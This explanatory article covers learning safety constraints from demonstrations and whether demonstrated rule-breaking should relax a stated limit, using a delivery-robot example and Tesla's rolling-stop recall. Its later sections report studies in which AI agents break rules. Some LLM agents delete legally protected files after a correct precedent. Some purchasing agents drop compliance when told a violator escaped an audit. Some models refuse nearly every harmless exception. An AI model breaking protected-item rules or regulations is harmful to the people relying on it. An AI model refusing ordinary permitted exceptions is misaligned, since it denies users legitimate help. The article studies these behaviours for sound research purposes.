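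The cart from the discussion of safety filters shows why. It must stay 0.5 m from an edge and needs 0.32 m to stop from 0.8 m/s, so a careful driver moving at that speed never comes within 0.82 m of the edge. Being 0.7 m from the edge is harmless in itself, but no demonstration passes through that position at 0.8 m/s. A driver who avoids the forbidden strip and one who avoids every state that leads to it drive identically, so no recording can distinguish the two rules.

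The proof assumes a perfect optimiser and that both the demonstrators and the learner visit every state open to them. In that case, a classifier trained to separate their states marks exactly the tube after one round. Qadri and colleagues checked this in simulation by steering two cars around a circular obstacle, one with about twice the other's range of speed and steering. With about 200 demonstrations per car, the learned constraints resembled the tubes that a reachability solver had computed, and the less agile car had the larger one. Errors appeared where there were few demonstrations.

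This result is helpful for building a filter, since the filter needs the safe set and the learned constraint supplies it directly. It also means that the constraint depends on the brakes of the machine that made the recordings. Transfer to another machine can go wrong in two ways:

- **To a more agile machine.** A cart that brakes at 4 m/s² needs only 0.08 m to stop from 0.8 m/s. Under the constraint learned from the weaker cart, it would stay 0.82 m away when 0.58 m would do. The result is safe but needlessly cautious.
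- **To a less agile machine.** If the recorded cart could stop instantly, the learned constraint would be the half-metre strip alone. An engineer can safely train a new policy for an ordinary cart under that constraint, because a policy that never enters the strip has to brake in time. Using everything outside the strip as a filter's safe set would be dangerous. The filter would accept 0.8 m/s at 0.6 m, where the ordinary cart can no longer stop.

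Qadri and colleagues note that much of the earlier work used agile simulated machines, for which the tube and the failure region are nearly the same. That may partly explain why the constraint that Anwar and colleagues learned transferred so well. Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure region itself by collecting demonstrations from machines that move differently and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids, but they have not tested this.

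### Mixtures of safe demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), works out what must be allowed instead of guessing what is forbidden, and it does not need to know the demonstrators' rewards. The expected cost of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of their expected costs, so if every demonstrator's expected cost is below a limit, every mixture's is too, whatever the limit is.

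The engineer describes each demonstrator by a list of average totals, such as time spent close to other cars or above a certain speed. CoCoRL then constructs the set of all weighted averages of these lists, called their convex hull. An ordinary constrained learner optimises the new task's reward while keeping its own totals inside that set. Suppose one careful courier always takes the middle route, another always takes the long route, and the totals record how often each route is used. The set contains every mixture of those two routes, and the fastest policy it allows always takes the middle one.

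The choice of totals matters when a rule applies to every trip. If the engineer recorded only each courier's collision risk, the set would contain every policy with a risk between 0.1% and 0.4%. A robot could then take the short route on 16% of trips and the long route on the rest, for an average risk of 0.4%, but it would break the operator's limit every time it took the short route.

Lindner and colleagues prove that their set of policies is the largest that guarantees safety, because for any policy outside it, some rules would make that policy unsafe and every demonstrator optimal. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to this set can do little more than replay old behaviour, so it may perform very badly on a new task. Both points are correct, and the choice of method depends on whether the engineer trusts a list of candidate constraints. Such a list lets the learner go beyond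 the demonstrations, but it may be wrong.

In simulated grids, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, while methods that inferred a reward did not. In a driving simulator, it learned from cars turning left and right at a junction, then had to drive straight on in one test and handle more aggressive traffic in another. It stayed safe in both tests and performed well once it had about 200 demonstrations. When the optimiser found no policy within the set, the car stopped before the junction and earned no reward. The reward-inferring methods usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and following distances when these conflicted with the new reward.

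All of CoCoRL's guarantees require safe demonstrators. If the 100 delivery trips include a person who always took the short route, the set contains that policy, and a robot rewarded for speed will adopt it and collide on 2% of trips. If the engineer treats all 100 trips as one demonstrator, the set shrinks to a single point and the robot has to reproduce the 1.49% collision rate. Lindner and colleagues leave learning from possibly unsafe demonstrations to future work.

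### From an inferred constraint to a safety filter

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses an inferred constraint to train the barrier function of a safety filter. The method needs a model of how the machine moves and a controller that heads for the goal but ignores safety. In each round, the controller runs with a filter based on the current constraint, and a network learns to separate the states the controller reaches from those the demonstrators reached. The finished network then labels new runs as safe or unsafe, and the barrier function is trained on those labels.

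The table compares the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels.

| Simulated task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, inferred labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that moves freely in a plane | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
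| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The inferred labels were nearly as good as the true ones on the simpler machines but much worse on the quadrotor. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that speeds up training. Without it, the quadrotor collided in 9.3% of runs. The results also depend heavily on the threshold above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing it by comparing performance on validation data, but if nobody has written down the constraint, an engineer may have no collision rate to compare.

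Learning a constraint by trial and error can itself be dangerous, because the learner explores before it knows what to avoid. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the unsafe examples inside a model instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a model of the machine's movement to the safe demonstrations.
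2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, alter the actions at random, and simulate what would have followed.
3. Keep the variants that would have earned more than the demonstrator did, including an estimate of the reward after the stretch ends.
4. Train a network to forbid the retained variants and permit the demonstrations.

If the demonstrator was optimal and the model is exact, every variant of the demonstration that earns more reward must break the unknown constraint. The network's training also uses the assumption that the demonstrations are optimal. If the demonstrator stops where going further would earn more reward, a constraint must rule out going further. For example, if a cart earns more the closer it gets to an edge but always stops half a metre away, the constraint boundary must be half a metre from the edge.

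In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the true and inferred forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71. The best competing method averaged 0.43, even though it also learned from runs that could include violations. A planner that used the inferred maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for the competing method. On five simulated walking and running tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97%. The improvements are large, but a robot that spends 4% of its time in forbidden areas is still unsafe.

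Because the method assumes that demonstrators act optimally, it can infer false constraints from timid ones. If someone drives slowly across an open yard for no particular reason, the learner treats every faster variant as a violation and infers a speed limit that does not exist. A reckless demonstrator leaves few better variants to forbid, so the learner infers too few constraints.

### Adding an inferred constraint to a stated one

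Suppose the yard also contains a flower bed, and driving across it would take only 8 seconds. The model fitted to the demonstrators predicts that they would cross it on 53% of trips if nothing prevented them. None of the 100 recorded trips did, so the learner infers that something forbids it. This inference uses all 70 short-route trips, because trips that ignored the collision limit can still be reliable evidence about a rule the demonstrators kept.

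An inferred constraint of this kind may be added to the stated one, but it can't replace it without a separate decision by the person who set the rule. The robot then has to satisfy both:

$$J_c(\pi) \le d \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat c}(\pi) \le \hat d,$$

where c and d are the stated cost and limit, and ĉ and d̂ are the inferred ones. For the delivery robot, this means taking no route with a collision risk above 0.5% and staying off the flower bed. The stated limit applies to each trip, so c has to record whether a trip breaks it and d has to be zero.

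The two sources need different treatment because failing to infer a prohibition doesn't make a route permitted. From the 100 trips, the learner infers no prohibition on any of the three routes, and it would do the same if all three were perfectly safe. The missing prohibition shows only that someone took each route, which the operator already knew from the table of demonstrations.

The engineer should also apply the stated constraint before inferring any others. Otherwise the learner would report the operator's own limit as a newly inferred one. Chou and colleagues treat some constraints as known, list only the paths that satisfy them and score better on the objective than the demonstrations, and infer an unknown constraint from that list. If the engineer removes the short route before analysing the 30 compliant trips, the model predicts 82% on the middle route and 18% on the long one. The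 actual shares are 67% and 33%, and since people used both routes, neither can be prohibited.

Wrongly adding a constraint usually does less harm than wrongly removing one, but it can still cause problems. If the only recordings came from the ten people who took the long route, the learner would forbid the middle route as well, and every delivery would take 20 seconds. If building work then closed the long route, the robot would have no permitted way to the door. The method of Andrews and colleagues, which ranks constraints by importance, suits this situation when the stated limit ranks above the inferred ban. The robot can then set aside the ban, or preferably call a person to do so, and take the middle route, which is within the operator's 0.5% limit.

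The engineer should also show each inferred constraint to the operator in plain words, such as "nobody drove over the flower bed". The operator may know that the wheels sink there, or that drivers avoid the spot because the gardener once complained, though the flowers are now gone. The operator can then confirm the constraint, which makes it a stated one, or delete it if it turns out to be a habit.

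## When a demonstrated violation is a reason to relax the rule

An operator can delete an inferred constraint that turns out to be a habit. The operator may also have to decide whether to drop a constraint they wrote. The people who steered the delivery robot broke the 0.5% limit on 70 of 100 trips, and skilled people sometimes ignore a rule because it is wrong. One can defensibly treat such breaches as irrelevant to the limit, as evidence against it, or as a reason to ask the operator to reconsider it.

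### Why a breach might never count

The operator is responsible for what happens in the yard, including to people who had no say in how anyone steered the robot. The demonstrators are good at steering, but that gives them no authority to decide how much danger other people should accept, so their violations don't change the rule, however often they occur.

Demonstrators are also badly placed to judge the risk. Someone who made seven trips along the short route had an 87% chance of seeing no collision, so they might sincerely believe the limit is too strict.

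Loosening a limit whenever people break it encourages them to break it. For example, demonstrators paid by the trip could get a higher limit by ignoring the current one. Limits set from the demonstrators' own cost have this weakness.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares a prohibition with a rule that an agent learns from experience. In its model, copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and keeping a rule of conduct. Each time, the environment rewards one choice, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce. A learning agent makes each choice in proportion to how often it has earned the reward, while an agent under a prohibition never breaks the rule. The table covers 139 encounters with a sound rule, one that the environment never rewards breaking.

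| Agent | Expected violations | Chance that one copy never violates | Chance that 100 copies never violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with no initial opinion | 4.5 | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| Learner that starts as if it had seen 10,000 rewards for keeping the rule | 0.014 | 98.6% | 25% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the delivery robot learned this way and counted every recorded trip as a reward for what the demonstrator did. It would take the short route on 70% of trips if it started with no preference, and on 0.7% if it started with a strong one. Although 0.7% is small, the operator's limit applies to every trip.

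A mistaken prohibition can be disastrous in this model. If the environment rewards breaking the rule 5% of the time, the agent under the prohibition dies out the first time this happens, after 20 encounters on average. This result assumes that a copy that makes the wrong choice leaves no descendants. Brennan and colleagues show that when refusing does less harm, always keeping the rule can be the best policy even if breaking it is occasionally right. This milder case covers the delivery robot, which loses four seconds by keeping off the short route, but not a robot that refuses to cross a forbidden line during a fire.

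An engineer can build this view into the learning method. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), a robot infers its task from demonstrations, but the learning process has to respect a safety formula fixed beforehand. The method assumes that people more often demonstrate the behaviour they prefer. By that measure, the delivery demonstrators prefer the short route, but a safety formula that forbids it would still exclude it.

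*JEDI* reports a policy that learned to follow explicit instructions and to use demonstrations for whatever the instructions left unspecified. The test was about the order in which a robot put objects away, and this learned tendency does not guarantee that the robot will follow a safety rule.

### Why it might count as evidence

People write rules with particular situations in mind, and the words may not capture what they want in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) makes this point about reward functions. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She never imagines that the robot will meet lava, so her reward function leaves lava out. In the situations she has in mind, penalising lava would not change the robot's behaviour, so its absence from the reward function doesn't show whether she minds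 the robot driving into it.

The method treats the written reward as an observation. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights the designer wrote down and $w^*$ for the weights that express what she wants, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big).$$

Here φ(ξ) lists the features of a run ξ, such as the number of steps on grass, and the average is over the runs the robot would make with the written weights in the designer's intended environment. A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

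The same reasoning applies to the delivery operator. Suppose the operator wrote the 0.5% limit with the daytime yard in mind, when people are always walking through it. The operator may want to limit all collisions, or only collisions with people. Either aim would lead to the same daytime rule, so we can't tell from its wording which one the operator has. At night, when the yard is empty, the short route is ruled out only if the operator wants to limit all collisions. If careful drivers kept the limit by day and broke it only at night, their trips would be some evidence that the operator wants to limit only collisions with people.

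Uncertainty about a rule can also be a reason for more caution, rather than for relaxing the rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their inference with cautious planning, and in simulated grids the robot avoided lava that its written reward did not account for. The delivery operator might want a stricter limit when children are in the yard.

A deeper difficulty with treating the rule as only one more observation is that no finite amount of trust in the designer makes the rule a hard constraint. One approximation in *Inverse Reward Design* replaces the written reward with the behaviour it would produce and counts that behaviour as a number of demonstrations, which grows with the engineer's trust in the designer. If the operator's limit counted as 1,000 imaginary compliant trips, a policy cloned from those and the 100 real ones would still take the short route on 6% of trips.

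#### What the breaches show about the price of a collision

As calculated earlier, a consistent demonstrator who prefers the short route to the middle one treats a collision as equivalent to less than 250 seconds of travel time. By the same calculation, the 20 trips along the middle route imply a value between 250 and 2,000 seconds, and the ten trips along the long route imply a value above 2,000. An engineer who uses the recordings to estimate how bad a collision is has to account for those 30 trips as well.

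These values also reflect the operator's own loss from a collision. If that loss is 600 seconds, as in the earlier example, the short route is worse than the middle one by 5.6 seconds per trip on average. The demonstrators' choice would be right for the operator only if the loss were less than about four minutes, which is plausible for scuffed paint but not for an injured child.

#### How much 70 breaches should change the operator's mind

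Suppose the operator starts with a 5% doubt about whether the limit is sound. Suppose also that demonstrators would break a mistaken limit on 70% of trips and a sound one on 60%, because a shortcut is tempting either way. If the 100 trips are independent, the odds that the limit is mistaken become

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\Big(\frac{0.7}{0.6}\Big)^{70}\times\Big(\frac{0.3}{0.4}\Big)^{30} \approx 0.053 \times 8.7 \approx 0.46,$$

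which is a probability of 31%.

The trips are probably not independent, so the number of separate decisions matters far more than the number of trips. If everyone copied the first person's route, the 100 trips amount to one observation. The odds then rise only by a factor of 0.7/0.6, and the doubt reaches about 6%. If ten people each made ten trips and seven of them always took the short route, the doubt also reaches only about 6%.

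The calculation is also sensitive to small changes in the number of breaches. With 65 breaches instead of 70, the doubt would end at 4.8%, slightly lower than it started, even if the trips were independent. The result depends on how often people break sound rules, which nobody has measured for this yard.

Even a 31% chance that the limit is mistaken would not justify relaxing it. If the limit is mistaken, suppose collisions carry no penalty and the short route saves 4 seconds per trip. If the limit is sound, the short route loses 5.6 seconds per trip. Relaxing the limit would then lose 0.69 × 5.6 − 0.31 × 4, or about 2.6 seconds per trip on average. The chance of a mistake would have to exceed 58% before relaxing the limit saved time on average. Asking the operator takes very little effort, though, so a 31% chance is more than enough reason to ask.

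#### When words and conduct conflict

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider someone who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better and give in to temptation. Multiplying the evidence from her words and her choices works badly here because at least one of the models used to interpret them is wrong. Every hypothesis about what she wants then fits one source poorly, and the highest-scoring one may mean very little.

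They suggest the robot become less certain instead. It should keep a range of possible goals, including compromises between the two sources, act where the sources agree, and gather more information about the rest. It may start a plan that could have a large effect, but it should pause before any action that would make one of the possible goals unattainable. They tested ways of combining the sources only in a small simulated environment.

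The delivery robot can easily follow this advice. The operator and the demonstrators agree that the parcel should reach the door. If the robot takes the middle route today, it can still switch to the short route tomorrow, but it cannot undo a collision.

But Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider one person whose words and actions conflict, while the delivery robot's rule and recordings come from different people. If the operator had steered the 70 trips, the recordings would be much better evidence of what the operator wants.

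### Asking the person who wrote the rule

A breach can also prompt a proposal that the owner of the rule accepts or rejects. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, tested this idea with 31 people. Each participant drew traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of a simulated industrial site. The rules included one-way roads, zones to avoid and zones with reduced speed, and participants drew 21 on average. The system then proceeded as follows:

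1. It planned a path that kept all of the participant's rules.
2. It showed that path beside an alternative that might break some of them, with the travel time of each and the broken rules highlighted.
3. The participant chose one, and the chosen path became the new standard for that errand.
4. It used the choice to narrow its estimate of how much each rule mattered, and repeated the comparison up to 20 times.

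Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative, and participants chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons. Average travel time fell from 1.81 to 1.55 times that of a robot with no rules. People who had written more rules tended to accept more alternatives, which suggests many had not realised how much their rules would slow the robot.

This is good evidence that people write rules they are willing to relax, but not that they would relax rules about danger. The participants knew that the robot avoided obstacles whatever they drew, and no real person was at risk. Wilde and colleagues also exclude rules that are mandatory for safety, because their method gives every rule it covers a value in seconds. Someone who prefers a path that breaks a rule and saves four seconds has shown that the rule is worth at most four seconds to them. If breaking the same rule would save six seconds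 on another errand, the system treats the breach as acceptable there too, without asking.

For the collision limit, the engineer should therefore propose a specific exception instead of inferring a trade-off between collisions and time. The proposal should state the danger as clearly as the benefit. Participants in Wilde and colleagues' study saw the time saved as a number but the broken rule only as a name and a highlighted area. The delivery operator should see that, compared with the middle route, the short route would save 67 minutes and cause 16 more collisions over 1,000 trips.

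### Which breaches are worth asking about

An operator who receives 70 separate proposals will soon stop reading them. The engineer can answer four questions before sending any.

Whether a violation is a reason to relax the rule depends partly on whether the demonstrator knew the rule and had the authority to suspend it. People who didn't know about the limit were not disagreeing with it, so the engineer can tell them about it and record new trips. People who knew the limit and broke it may have had a reason, so it makes sense to ask them. If they had the authority to suspend the rule, the recording shows an authorised exception, as when a police officer waves cars through a red light. That exception covers the recorded occasion, not every later one.

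**Was a compliant route available?** In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options, where people are more likely to choose options with higher reward. Demonstrations don't come with a list of those options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing them wrong can lead to wrong conclusions.

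In the delivery robot example, the evidence from a short trip depends on which other routes the driver knew about and could take. Suppose one driver is indifferent to collisions and another considers a collision as bad as a 600-second delay. With all three routes open, the model of imperfect choice used earlier for the demonstrators predicts that the first driver takes the short route on 69% of trips and the second on 15%. A single short trip therefore multiplies the odds that the driver is the indifferent one by about 4.5. If the driver did not know about the middle route, the factor falls to 2.2. If a lorry had blocked the other two routes, both drivers would have taken the short one, so the trip would be no evidence of how bad the driver considers a collision.

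**Who bears the risk?** A person who accepts danger for themselves may be the best judge of whether it is worthwhile. On the short route, the demonstrator saves four seconds while someone crossing the yard may get hurt, so the demonstrator's willingness to take it is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

People weigh what a breach achieves and how large it is. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people scenarios in which a policy conflicted with the circumstances, and varied the size of the exception.

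| Scenario | Response |
|---|---|
| Flour for a birthday cake costs one cent more than a friend's limit | 92% would buy it |
| Someone has fainted on the pavement beyond a red light | 83% would drive through |
| A family earns one dollar too much for welfare benefits | 79% would approve them |
| A shirt arrived torn, and the company takes back only shirts in original condition | 73% would accept the return |
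| An address is 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 60% would deliver |
| An address is 15 miles outside the delivery area | 9% would deliver |

The short route most resembles the last case, because it saves four seconds at four times the risk limit. A route with a 0.51% risk would be closer to the address just outside the boundary. In the red-light case, the driver also takes the risk to help someone else. These answers show what people would do as an employee or a friend, which is the demonstrators' position, but not whether the company or the other friend would agree.

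An exception to the rule should depend on a situation the robot can reliably recognise. "Take the short route when the yard is empty" is a possible rule if the robot can tell when the yard is empty, but "take the short route when it seems fine" is too vague to apply. If the breaches occurred in all kinds of conditions, the proposal amounts to raising the limit everywhere, and the operator should evaluate it as a general increase.

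For the delivery robot, the answers give little reason to relax the limit. A compliant route was available, other people bore the risk, and the recordings show no pattern in the breaches. One message to the operator about all 70 trips is enough.

### Exceptions that spread to other cases

A learner can draw the wrong lesson even from an authorised exception. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in 13 small language models that act on a user's files, refunds or software packages. Each model worked through ten requests, the seventh of which involved a restricted item, such as a file that lawyers had ordered the company to keep. In one version, the third item had carried the same kind of restriction, but someone with authority had lifted it, so deleting the item was correct. In the other version, the third item was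 ordinary.

The correct deletion made every model more likely to delete the protected item afterwards. The share of sessions with a violation rose from 5% to 53% for Nemotron-3.5, the worst affected, from 0.5% to 23% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from zero to 0.3% for the least affected model.

Further tests suggest that the models copied their own earlier decision instead of checking the new item. When the researchers edited the record to show that the model had skipped the third item, it became more likely to skip the seventh. Changing the recorded decision on an ordinary item had only about a fifth of that effect. Most of the models questioned judged the protected item to be allowed, so they were not knowingly breaking the rule.

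The task instructions in these tests did not state the restriction. In a separate customer-service test, Tian and colleagues gave the agent a written rule not to lift a line's suspension after the contract has ended. All four models they tried broke this rule more often just after correctly lifting a similar suspension than after making a different permitted change.

Other experiments have used examples that openly conflict with a written instruction. *IHEval* (2025) put formatting rules in the system message, where a developer instructs a model before the conversation starts. The models' score fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more of the earlier conversation contradicted those rules. Breaking a formatting rule is harmless, so these scores measure how strongly examples influence a model, but not how it would weigh danger.

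*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants under an environmental regulation that made compliant suppliers nearly twice as expensive. Telling the models that another company's agent had escaped an audit lowered compliance, with significant drops of 41 and 28 percentage points in two models. Telling them that another company had been fined raised one model's compliance from 8% to 92%. Such news shows how likely a violator is to get caught, not whether the regulation is a good one, and a demonstration without a collision can mislead a learner in the same way.

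Language models can also be too strict. DiSorbo and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on their scenarios, and the models refused nearly every exception, including the flour priced one cent over the limit. Training on people's yes-or-no answers helped in some cases, but training on their explanations worked better. With 50 explained examples, OpenAI's models also made more human-like decisions in unfamiliar scenarios. Models seem to generalize better from the reason for an exception than from the exception alone.

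For a robot that learns from recordings, the remedy is to attach a reason and scope to each exception. In Tian and colleagues' tests, writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect. A more permanent remedy was to train the models on sessions that showed a released item together with a similar protected one, which brought nearly all sessions back into compliance. If the delivery operator allows the short route on one night when the yard is shut, the training data should pair that trip with one from an ordinary night, when the robot takes the middle route.

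### When no option keeps every rule

The second question is hard when every available option breaks something. Suppose building work has closed the middle and long routes. The robot could take the short route, wait in the depot, or cross the flower bed and the lawn, where driving is against the rules. Suppose also that crossing the garden has a 0.3% collision risk.

| Option | Collision limit | Deliver today | Keep off the flower bed | Keep off the lawn |
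|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Across the garden | Kept | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Wait | Kept | Broken | Kept | Kept |

One approach is to drop as few rules as possible. In the minimal constraint removal problem, which Wilde and colleagues trace to Hauser (2014), a planner that finds no path looks for the smallest set of obstacles to remove so that it can reach the goal. If the parcel has to arrive, this approach selects the short route, because it breaks one rule and the garden route breaks two. The approach ignores how serious each violation is, so a crushed tulip counts as much as an injured person.

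Ranking the rules avoids this. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a system for self-driving cars that scores how badly an outcome breaks each rule. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The robot crosses the garden if the delivery operator ranks the collision limit first, delivery second and the garden last, but it waits if the garden ranks above delivery.

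The ranking need not be complete. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that one rule in a rulebook may rank above another, or the two may be equivalent or incomparable. The operator might treat the rules about the flower bed and the lawn as equivalent, and leave the rule about noise incomparable with both until a case requires a decision. When every pair of rules has a strict order, the rulebook ranks outcomes the same way as minimum-violation planning, in which the planner satisfies the most important rule as far as possible, then the next, and so on.

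The scores matter as well as the order. Suppose only two routes remained, with risks of 1% and 2%, both over the limit. If the score were 0 for "kept" and 1 for "broken", the routes would be equal, and the robot might take the faster one. A score that measures the excess over the limit favours the 1% route. Censi and colleagues recommend scores of this kind because they expect that a car will sometimes have to break a rule. They even score collisions with people, by the energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision will still brake.

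They also assume that some option must always be chosen, however bad. That suits a car moving too fast to stop, but a delivery robot can usually wait. Its planner needs to include waiting as an option, or it will treat avoidable conflicts as unavoidable.

A rulebook gives demonstrations a limited role. Censi and colleagues suggest that people set the safety rules and that less critical rules below them, such as how much clearance local drivers leave around an obstacle, be learned from data, so that even deliberately misleading data could not compromise safety. They also show that a new rule is certain to preserve the existing ranking of outcomes only if it is added below all the others. An engineer could therefore add "demonstrators prefer the short route" at the bottom of the delivery robot's list, where it would only decide between options that tie under the higher rules.

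People can still disagree morally about how to rank the rules. In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car that cannot avoid a collision can either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. A rulebook that ranks collisions for which the car is at fault above other collisions makes it hit the obstacle. Someone has to decide whether blame should matter that much, and Censi and colleagues would prefer that national regulation set such priorities after public debate. Recordings of drivers in emergencies show the drivers' own priorities, which the people entitled to decide may reject.

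### When the learner cannot explain a demonstration

Some apparent violations happen because the robot's model leaves something out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries cups close to the table. If the robot's list of things people care about does not include height above the table, every explanation it considers will be wrong, but an ordinary learner will still pick the least bad one.

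Engineers normally fix β, the reliability of people's choices, in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β along with the person's goals, so it can estimate how well its best explanation fits. If the person's choices look almost random under every goal the robot can represent, the estimate of β will be low, and the robot should doubt its own model before it changes its behaviour.

Suppose one of the delivery drivers took the middle route on ten trips with letters and the short route on ten trips with glassware. The robot's model includes only time and collision risk. Under this model, the trips with letters imply that the driver considers a collision worse than 250 seconds of extra travel time, and the trips with glassware imply that the driver considers it less bad than that. The single value that fits best is 250 seconds, which makes the two routes equally good and predicts the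 driver's choices no better than a coin toss.

The model might be missing the fact that the middle route crosses cobbles. Adding jolting to the model explains the driver's choices without implying a low penalty for collisions, and the short route stays forbidden. If the long route is smooth, the robot can carry glassware that way in 20 seconds, which protects the parcel and keeps to the limit.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can miss such a gap if its model explains the behaviour fairly well. If the driver had carried only glassware, a low collision penalty would have explained ten short trips perfectly. More varied demonstrations or a question to the person can expose the problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that when behaviour varies across demonstrations, a learner cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to a feature or just did not emphasise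 it. Its robot identifies the features that the demonstrations leave unclear and asks for new demonstrations that address them. People gave more informative demonstrations when the robot explained which feature was unclear.

The person can also name the missing feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language models to turn spoken or written corrections into changes to the robot's list of features. The method can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific, or hide one that is irrelevant. A driver who says "the cobbles break the glasses" would identify in one sentence a feature that the delivery robot could only guess at from 20 trips.

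If the long route were cobbled too, the drivers would have found a real conflict between keeping the parcel intact and staying within the collision limit. The engineer could then propose to the operator relaxing the limit only when the robot is carrying glass, which the robot can check before it leaves the depot.

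## A worked case: cars trained on human driving and the traffic rules drivers break

Cars that learn from human driving have the delivery robot's problem on a much larger scale. Drivers show them how to get across town smoothly, but also roll through stop signs and exceed speed limits. Both habits have caused trouble for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises and remains responsible for the car.

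### A rolling stop written into the software

At an all-way stop, common in the United States, every driver has to halt before entering the junction. In October 2020 Tesla released software that let cars in a limited test programme roll through without halting. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a form that manufacturers file with the US regulator, the company lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

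1. The driver had switched the function on in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Engineers wrote the function rather than having the car learn it from recordings. It resembled what many people do at an empty junction, but its conditions were far more precise than most drivers' habits.

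The rolling stop was a needless violation, because the car could always have stopped. Braking from 5.6 mph and pulling away again, both at a gentle 2 m/s², adds a little over a second, plus however long the car stands still. The fourth and fifth conditions are also weak because they require only that the car detected nobody, and someone could be there undetected. A full stop gives the car and its driver more time to notice a cyclist whom the cameras missed, so the function removed a safeguard in the cases where detection had failed.

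Tesla met with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and decided on a recall the next day. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and the remedy was a software update that disabled the function. Tesla estimated that all of those vehicles had the defect, because the defect was the function itself, working as designed. NHTSA explained in *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022) that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

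Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the rolling-stop function in its 15 months of use, but this is weak evidence that the function is safe. The recall report doesn't give the number of rolling stops, and even 10,000 without a crash would be consistent with a crash risk of about one in 3,300 per stop.

### Learning to stop from people who don't

In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive in a car running version 12 of FSD, which learned from videos of human driving. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk said the previous version had over 300,000 lines of control code and the new one had none for stopping at stop signs. At one junction, the car slowed but drove over the painted stop marking without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop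 signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted on it.

The 0.5% figure comes from a remark in a livestream, and Kothari reports neither the sample nor what counted as a stop. A stricter definition of a stop would give a lower figure. But imitation would have much the same problem if the figure were 5%.

If human drivers stop fully at 0.5% of stop signs, a perfect clone would do the same. To make it stop at 99% of signs by reweighting the recordings, an engineer would have to count each full stop about 20,000 times as heavily as each rolling one. Deleting the rolling stops would leave one recording in 200, and those left would probably be unrepresentative, because people who stop completely often do so for a crossing car or pedestrian. A policy trained on them could learn to stop for traffic instead of for the sign,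 and would then still roll through an empty junction.

New demonstrations can fill this gap. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, describes trained operators who drive by hand to record high-quality examples. Tesla says they have driven about two million miles in Europe. Such operators could stop at every stop sign, even when the junction is empty. Tesla doesn't say whether it solved the stop-sign problem this way.

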